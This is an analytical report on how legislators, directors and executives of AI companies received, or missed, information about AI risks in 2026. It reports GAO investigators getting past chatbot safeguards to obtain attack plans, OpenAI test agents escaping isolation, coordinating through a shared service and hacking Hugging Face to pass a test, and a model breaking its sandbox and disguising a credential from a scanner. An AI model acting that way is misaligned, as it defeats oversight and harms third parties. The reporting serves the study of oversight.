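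The warning that Congress had twelve months left did not come from a developer, but it was much harder to check than a claim that a model can break into a network, which can be tested in an afternoon. The warning depended on how fast AI would improve, how dangerous it would then be and how long a law would take to work, and experts disagreed widely about the first of these alone.

Lawmakers heard several warnings about AI that month. Researcher Jacob Coxon had just left the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and Dario Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow down. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes the responses. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for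 a special session. Speaker Johnson warned that emergency rules would lose "the race to China" and proposed that Congress meet with the heads of AI companies. The House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign, and none of the bills was close to passing.

Johnson and Sanders had heard much the same warnings but disagreed about whether losing a race with China was worse than losing control of AI. A better briefing on capabilities would not have settled their disagreement.

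### Sources that do not depend on developers

Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed the office. When it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million. It wrote some 750 reports, which usually set out options and left the choice to Congress.

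The Office of Technology Assessment's work on missile defence shows how an independent body can inform Congress. President Reagan's administration wanted a system that could shoot down Soviet missiles, and the contractors who would build it knew most about it. In 1988 the office's analysts, who had no contract to lose, concluded that there was a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used the system in a real war. The office's reports could take a year or two, which mattered less for a weapon decades away than it would for AI. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting budgets.

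The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the work of informing Congress about technology and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Between June and October 2024 it interviewed eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at the request of two senators, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. The auditors learned that developers do not always advertise their models' limitations. But the developers told them little about training data beyond the general information they had already published, according to GAO's *Generative AI Training Development and Deployment Considerations*.

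In a later briefing, GAO pointed out that developers' incentives mainly reward better performance rather than protection against misuse. GAO began a study of AI in cybersecurity in May 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Fellowships put specialists into congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists there since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. A fellow can explain a company's claim to a senator on the day it appears, sooner than a report could. But interested parties may fund the fellowships. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for a group of AI fellows placed through the AAAS. It had also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with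 money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A fellowship that is independent of companies may therefore still be tied to a funder with strong views.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, summarises published research for governments. Around a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. That edition covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Two weeks after that date, OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note at the front. The team has since published shorter updates between the yearly editions. It cannot make developers disclose anything, and Congress is only one of the report's many readers.

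### The covert chatbot tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how someone could misuse commercial AI tools. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers and tried to misuse the tools without the companies' knowledge. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) dates the tests to May 2026. GAO finished its report in October and published it on 18 November.

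MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how GAO tested four popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it chose using survey and web-traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario with mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused some requests or removed information, but investigators got past these safeguards every time. Within 12 hours, each chatbot had supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot gave which answers.

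Investigators then combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and checked the resulting plans with experts and site visits. They judged the plans "largely viable". WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) report mistakes, including inaccurate maps and walls the chatbots had overlooked.

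Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift, meaning how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that four trials were too few for statistical significance. If half of attempts succeeded, all four trials would still succeed about 6% of the time. The result makes a low success rate unlikely but does not show that safeguards always fail.

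In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT and that safety had improved considerably since, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI had also rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused more of them. The company judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the prompts behind them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

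GAO asked whether an investigator who kept trying ended up with a usable plan, and found that one did. That measure is closer to the danger than the failure rate of three in 325, or less than 1%, because an attacker can keep trying, as in hacking.

### What a six-month-old test tells a legislator

The replay does not show that Astra would resist the same investigators, because it reused prompts they had developed against an older model. They had kept changing their approach until something worked, and would presumably do so again with a new model. Outsiders had not verified OpenAI's result. But OpenAI was right that the test in May could not measure safeguards added afterwards.

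An old test can also understate the risk, because newer models are more capable. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples in six. A newer chatbot may refuse more often but give a more useful answer when it fails to refuse, so the net effect on the risk is unknown until someone repeats the test.

| Question for a legislator in November | What the May test supports |
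|---|---|
| Could a determined user get past the safeguards of popular chatbots? | Yes, in all four versions on sale in May |
| Can such a user still do it? | Probably, but nobody independent has checked the newer versions |
| Which company has the best safeguards? | Nothing, because the chatbots faced different scenarios |
| Do chatbots make an attack easier than a search engine does? | Nothing, because there was no comparison group |
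| Would a novice succeed as fast as the investigators did? | Little, because GAO said the time could vary with experience |

Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could log on and within 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The investigators had spent that time defeating the safeguards, and they built the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. The missing comparison would have helped to show whether an unskilled person could have done as well.

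The age of the result matters less to a legislator deciding whether to require independent testing. The relevant claim is that companies' own safeguards can fail without the companies noticing. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A specific technical requirement would need more recent evidence, which GAO could supply by repeating the tests every few months with a group of volunteers who use only a search engine.

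Hassan becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. She has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI, and that the committee will work on legislation.

### What moves legislators

In a field experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 US state legislators about AI policy. The emails contained either expert information, a story, or background about the think tank. Expert information and stories each raised engagement, such as clicks on a link to learn more, by roughly 30% compared with the background emails.

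A 30% rise can be small in absolute terms. If 10 in 100 offices would have clicked anyway, 13 would click after a story. The experiment also measured interest, not votes, and members of Congress have larger staffs than most state legislators. Still, it suggests that a vivid demonstration can get a politician's attention as well as a careful report can, whether or not the demonstration gives an accurate picture.

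*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, with about 760 mayors and other officials, the officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In the second, which covered 1,818 municipalities, researchers invited some mayors to a session about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. More than a year later, municipalities whose mayors had attended were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters, an increase of about a third.

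The Brazilian result probably overstates what good information would do in Congress. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and can be ordered by a mayor alone, while a law on frontier models has powerful opponents and needs both chambers and usually the president. The result still fits how Congress has behaved, because members have taken steps that don't need a majority. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies to demand explanations, and called for hearings, after the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. In November a cross-party group of House members formed a caucus on AI safety.

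### How companies influence what policymakers hear

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might bend American policy towards their own interests. The table's second column gives the number of interviews in which each mechanism came up. The examples in the last column come from events in Washington, not from the interviews.

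| Mechanism | Interviews, of 17 | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which issues get attention | 15 | Company heads at the opening Insight Forum |
| Advocacy: lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 | Nvidia's campaign against the Gain AI Act |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money or access | 10 | Company money for fellows from a scientific society |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 | Developers' reticence with GAO about training data |
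| Cultural capture through status: deference to prestigious people | 7 | Over 60 senators listening to company heads in silence |
| Media capture: shaping press coverage | 7 | Press reports that repeat a launch announcement |

The counts show which mechanisms the experts thought of, not how often each one works. The seventeen experts, chosen for their knowledge of policy, may also share a view of the companies. Agenda-setting is the hardest of the six mechanisms for a legislator to notice, because every statement a company makes may be true. For example, a senator who hears only about hacking, however accurately, will not learn about other risks.

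Deliberate influence is also hard to distinguish from ordinary expert advice. A meeting between a senator and an AI developer could be a sign of industry capture or just a way for her to learn about the technology, and only what she does afterwards, or whom else she consults, helps show which.

### The case for the companies, and Washington's impatience

Companies reply that nobody else could have told Congress this. In April 2026, only Anthropic and the few organisations it had given access to Mythos could say what the model could do, and GAO's interviews show how little outsiders learn without access. Company leaders' forecasts had also been more accurate than those of the public or most experts.

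Some AI executives gave warnings that went against their companies' commercial interests. Altman called for AI licensing in 2023, and Anthropic kept Mythos off the market. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. A company that only wanted to sell its product would be unlikely to tell its regulator that the product might be catastrophic.

Some of the companies' warnings came true within months, but the companies also stood to gain from giving them. A warning advertises how powerful the product is, and Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports that one specialist considers Anthropic's warnings pure hype. Licences would also have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a start-up. Neither objection shows that the warnings were false. Legislators can also learn from hearing several companies, because the companies contradict each other. In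 September, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic feared that the talks would leave the industry to police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

Kommersant's *Axios*, a summary of reporting by the American outlet of that name, describes members of Congress and White House officials who saw the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as a huge political burden. They complained that the executives frightened the public by swinging between promises of prosperity and predictions of doom. Their main advice was to do less and say less. They also resented Anthropic for withholding information about incidents that had affected government websites.

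The officials complained of too many general warnings and too few facts about particular incidents, but a company told to say less may provide less of both. In STAMP's terms, they were asking for less feedback from the only source that had told them about Mythos, before they had built another.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and some of the bills in circulation would create a legal right to information that now depends on companies' goodwill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals. Neither had consensus support in early December. The new House caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response, drawing partly on its members' industry contacts.

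## What OpenAI's directors were told, 2022–2026

Unlike a member of Congress, a director of an AI company has a legal right to read its files. OpenAI's directors had more power than most because their board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, so they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Yet directors who left in November 2023 say they learned about a major product from Twitter and about a breach of the safety rules from an employee in a corridor.

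### What the former directors say

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On a TED podcast in May 2024, she said that nobody had told the directors in advance about the release of ChatGPT, and that they found out on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

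Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described two cases in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. Both involved a joint safety board on which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed releases. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three contentious additions to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. The directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting, in which Altman had not mentioned it.

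Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, described the Indian test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied having used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 before the joint board had reviewed the test.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, under a largely new board, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In *The Economist*, Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, added that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on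 a model that had already been public for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

Their point about ChatGPT explains why executives may not have thought the release worth reporting, and it does not contradict Toner. Few people at OpenAI expected the product to matter much, so advance notice would have described a minor experiment, and the directors would probably have let it go ahead. The claims about the joint safety board are more serious. While deciding what to release, the directors wrongly believed that a check had worked, which was an error in their process model. They relied on the chief executive's word, which was reasonable until Toner saw the documents. All of these accounts come from people on one side of a bitter dispute or from reporters who interviewed them, but Microsoft's admission supports the one about India.

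### What the law lets a director believe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. Directors do not need a board vote to do this, and judges have called their access "essentially unfettered". If the company refuses, the director can sue, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper.

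A director's right to see company records has practical limits. A director has to know that a record exists before asking for it, and few part-time directors will sue a company whose board they sit on. Toner used the right in its simplest form when she asked for proof of the three approvals. The board could not have asked for proof that the Indian test was approved, because it did not know about the test.

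Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers, employees or committees tell them. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence. Few people would serve on a board without this rule, since no director can check everything. But it does not protect directors who have good reason to doubt what they were told. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by a chief executive who had not studied the terms.

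Directors also have a duty to set up a way of learning about serious problems. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referrals. The standard is lenient, and directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or had one and knowingly ignored it.

Two later cases made the duty stricter for a company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. On the facts alleged, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers knew of positive listeria tests, but the board's minutes showed no sign that they had told the directors. In 2021,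 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit over two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The shareholders claimed that Boeing's directors heard about aircraft safety only when managers chose to raise it. Both cases ended in settlements. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

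A director can meet all of these duties and still be wrong about the technology. If a chief executive tells the board that a safety panel has approved three features when it has approved only one, Section 141(e) protects a director who relies on that report in good faith. The panel and the briefing count as a reporting system, so the director also meets the *Caremark* duty. The company can then sell the two unreviewed features without any director having broken the law.

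It is also uncertain whether the duty extends to beliefs about what AI can do. *Caremark* claims usually concern lawbreaking, and in a 2009 Citigroup case the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee mortgage losses, which it treated as a business risk. A board that underestimated a model's hacking skill might have the same defence. California weakened that defence by passing SB 53, under which a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework.

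### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, within two weeks of losing both leaders of the team that worked on controlling future, more capable AI, who had resigned. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee. The committee could consult outside experts such as Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, but Joyce was already advising the company on security. An adviser hired by management may give directors excellent advice, but directors cannot count on that adviser to contradict management.

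In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI now called the committee independent because it no longer included any executives. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. But it still got its information from the people whose releases it might delay, since company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases.

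A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the plan protected the charity's assets. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), 18 months of investigation and long negotiations secured concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety.

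Delaware's attorney general published the terms, which gave the committee more power and its chair more information:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees.
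- The chair receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given on safety and security.

The last two terms matter because Section 220 covers mainly the records of the corporation on whose board a director sits. At the time of the change, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company, and the terms gave him roughly the access the others had by law. But the chair is entitled to a copy of the information that reaches the company's directors, so anything executives leave out of the board papers will be missing from the chair's copy too. The Foundation also has a right of access to the company's employees, which could be more useful if the committee regularly questions staff without their managers present.

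A right to management's information does not help directors when management does not know either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state filed the complaint on 16 November, about a year after negotiating the concessions, and sued both the Foundation and the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

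### Who receives the reports at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's shareholders and founders share power over the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no part of the company. The trust gained the right to choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority, and must receive notice of certain major decisions. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has no comparable board. It is part of Alphabet, whose directors oversee AI along with search, advertising and the company's other businesses. The table compares the written rules as they stood in 2025.

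| Developer | Who judges the test results first | When directors hear | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by a staff body, the Safety Advisory Group | Before major releases and in regular reports | Executives |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs its safety policy | After the two decide to proceed, but before the company acts | The same two officers |
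| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of managers | The safety framework fixes no time | Alphabet's ordinary risk reporting |

Unlike OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's rules of that period required officers to send the board and the trust the full capability report, along with any comments from staff and outside experts. Directors could therefore see whether people who knew the model disagreed with the report's conclusions. The officers still chose most of the outside experts, but withholding an objection would have violated company policy.

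Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic Risk Reports, and the August report shows how much a summary can hide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

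The public sentence was literally true, but a director who read only that could have thought a doubling was still some way off. Officers also write summaries for their boards, and directors can rarely consult an outsider who has read the longer document. METR did review the August report, but it did not publish its reviews until 20 October and 5 November, about two to three months later.

### Three dismissed researchers

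OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test from employees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies.

OpenAI had been looking for the source of an article about the design of its Astra model. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, to disappear. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not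 dismissed them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, the messaging app they used, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he followed the company's policies as they stood while staff were still working out rules for the unprecedented inquiry. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.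 Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The committee could find out more, since the Foundation is allowed to question the company's employees, but the researchers had to write to the committee from outside.

Balesni's proposal asked AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, because reading it is one of the main ways to detect misbehaviour. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member, which would mean that at least one director heard a warning about the technology directly from someone who worked on it, rather than through an executive. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who don't know which rule the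 three dismissed employees broke cannot be sure they are following it.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would also help the company protect its secrets, since a written rule is easier to enforce.

California law provides a narrower channel. Under SB 53, a large developer must let employees who work on critical safety risks report anonymously if they believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This lets a specific concern reach the board even if an executive would rather not pass it on. But the law might not have covered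 Balesni's proposal, which concerned a design that companies might adopt later, and a board could approve a release before it sees a relevant report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and then Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Such evaluators could tell directors things that executives would not say or do not know. How well this works depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and who reads the full report.

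Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners away, Anthropic invited METR and could end the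 arrangement.

The first report also came out under more restrictive terms than the announcement had described. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, which is why so much of the evidence is missing. A director of Anthropic can request the unredacted text under Section 220 if the company holds a copy. The trustees are not directors, so their access depends on their agreement with the company.

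OpenAI had already run a smaller trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that company staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what it removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

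A director who saw only the summary would have known that flaws existed but could not have judged how serious they were. Under the terms the evaluators described, the company received the full report, and the committee would see it only if someone at the company passed it on.

OpenAI's next round improved on this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each person and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.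 Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Under these terms, the committee, unlike the public, will receive the complete findings, which OpenAI cannot redact or edit. Transluce can also go to the committee directly if a dispute with executives is not resolved. Of the arrangements OpenAI has described, this comes closest to giving directors information that does not depend on management, although OpenAI can still limit what Transluce sees.

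Other terms limit what evaluators can learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

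*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined. This rule guards against publishing gossip as fact. But the directors learned about India from an employee's remark, and an employee with a similar story today would have to tell it through a process that begins by informing the company.

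Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable". OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge.

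OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, and four groups can cover more ground than one, but the narrow scope matters more to directors than to the public because directors need to hear about problems that nobody thought to include. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. It examined each participating company as a whole, including the models it used internally, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases. Each company received a private report. A board that waits for reports about releases learns too late about risks that arise during training or testing, as the Hugging Face attack did.

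### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with a structure that any bank director would recognise. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
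2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer would be the largest change for a company like Google, whose directors had no committee devoted to AI safety. For OpenAI, it mostly restates what the Safety and Security Committee is supposed to do, but the auditor's report now goes to directors under a commitment the company has made to the president.

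On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before that meeting, and the committee may have to judge compliance with standards finished the same day. Directors will therefore probably learn more at the first meeting about the company's plans than about its models. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January, so OpenAI's committee may have one set of independent findings for the meeting, though on a narrow subject.

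The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter point out that a company that breaks a public commitment may still be sued for deceptive practices, and that courts and insurers may come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care. They also note that the signatories want every developer of frontier models to adopt the layers.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, a listed company's audit committee, a committee of directors, appoints, pays and oversees the outside financial auditor. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and it must have a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. The accord sets a deadline for the companies to hire an auditor but doesn't specify that the directors should choose it. An auditor who hopes that executives will renew the contract has a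 reason to please them, whoever receives the report.

### Would the directors have heard about India?

The 2022 Indian test is a useful check on these devices because the directors needed to know about it and their executives did not tell them. The judgements in the last column are estimates.

| Device | Is it independent of management? | Would it have revealed the Indian test? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to inspect records | Yes, once a director knows what to ask for | Only if a director had asked for the approval of every test |
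| Board safety committee | Not by itself, because executives brief it | Only if an executive had mentioned the test |
| Technical adviser | If the directors choose and pay the adviser | Probably, if the adviser had compared a list of tests with the list of approvals |
| Embedded evaluator | Partly, because management sets the scope and access | Unlikely on OpenAI's terms of 2026, which do not centre on partners' products |
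| Employee who speaks to directors | Yes, but management can dismiss the employee | Yes, as happened |

OpenAI and Anthropic have developed the adviser less than any other mechanism, although it may be the cheapest. A competent person could compare two lists in about a day, and Section 141(e) would protect directors who relied on the result.

These measures are also more useful together. An employee who meets a director in a corridor may be able to say only that something went wrong, but the director then knows which records to request, can use the inspection right to get them, and can have an adviser interpret them. The board of 2022 already had the inspection right, but it got the tip about India by chance.

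## What OpenAI's executives believed before the Hugging Face attack, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and looked outside the test for ways to pass.

OpenAI's executives were closer to these agents than any regulator or director. Employees told the *New York Times* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The executives' beliefs have to be inferred, mostly from the company's decisions and from what it later wrote about its controls. Those decisions made sense only if the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another, if they would keep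 to their tasks, and if monitoring would detect when they did not.

The table compares these assumptions with what happened. Most dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The last column shows whether the feedback was absent, late, or received but discounted.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's decisions assumed | What was happening | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Testing can go ahead with the existing monitoring | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these tests | Received and discounted: two employees complained |
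| 12 May | Agents in separate runs cannot communicate | An agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, and others soon did the same | Absent at first |
| 26 May | Agents denied internet access are offline | Some had got online | Late: a team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp it |
| 27 June | A hacking test that sets off an alarm can continue | Agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before | Received and discounted by on-call staff |
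| 7 July | Repairs have restored the isolation | Agents were online again within about a day | Absent: still no monitoring of reasoning |
| 17 July | OpenAI may be among the victims of the attack on Hugging Face | Its own agents were the attackers | Late: OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

### An earlier model that got past its sandbox

OpenAI had already seen a model escape from a sandbox, the closed environment in which the company runs an agent's actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results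 on GitHub. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

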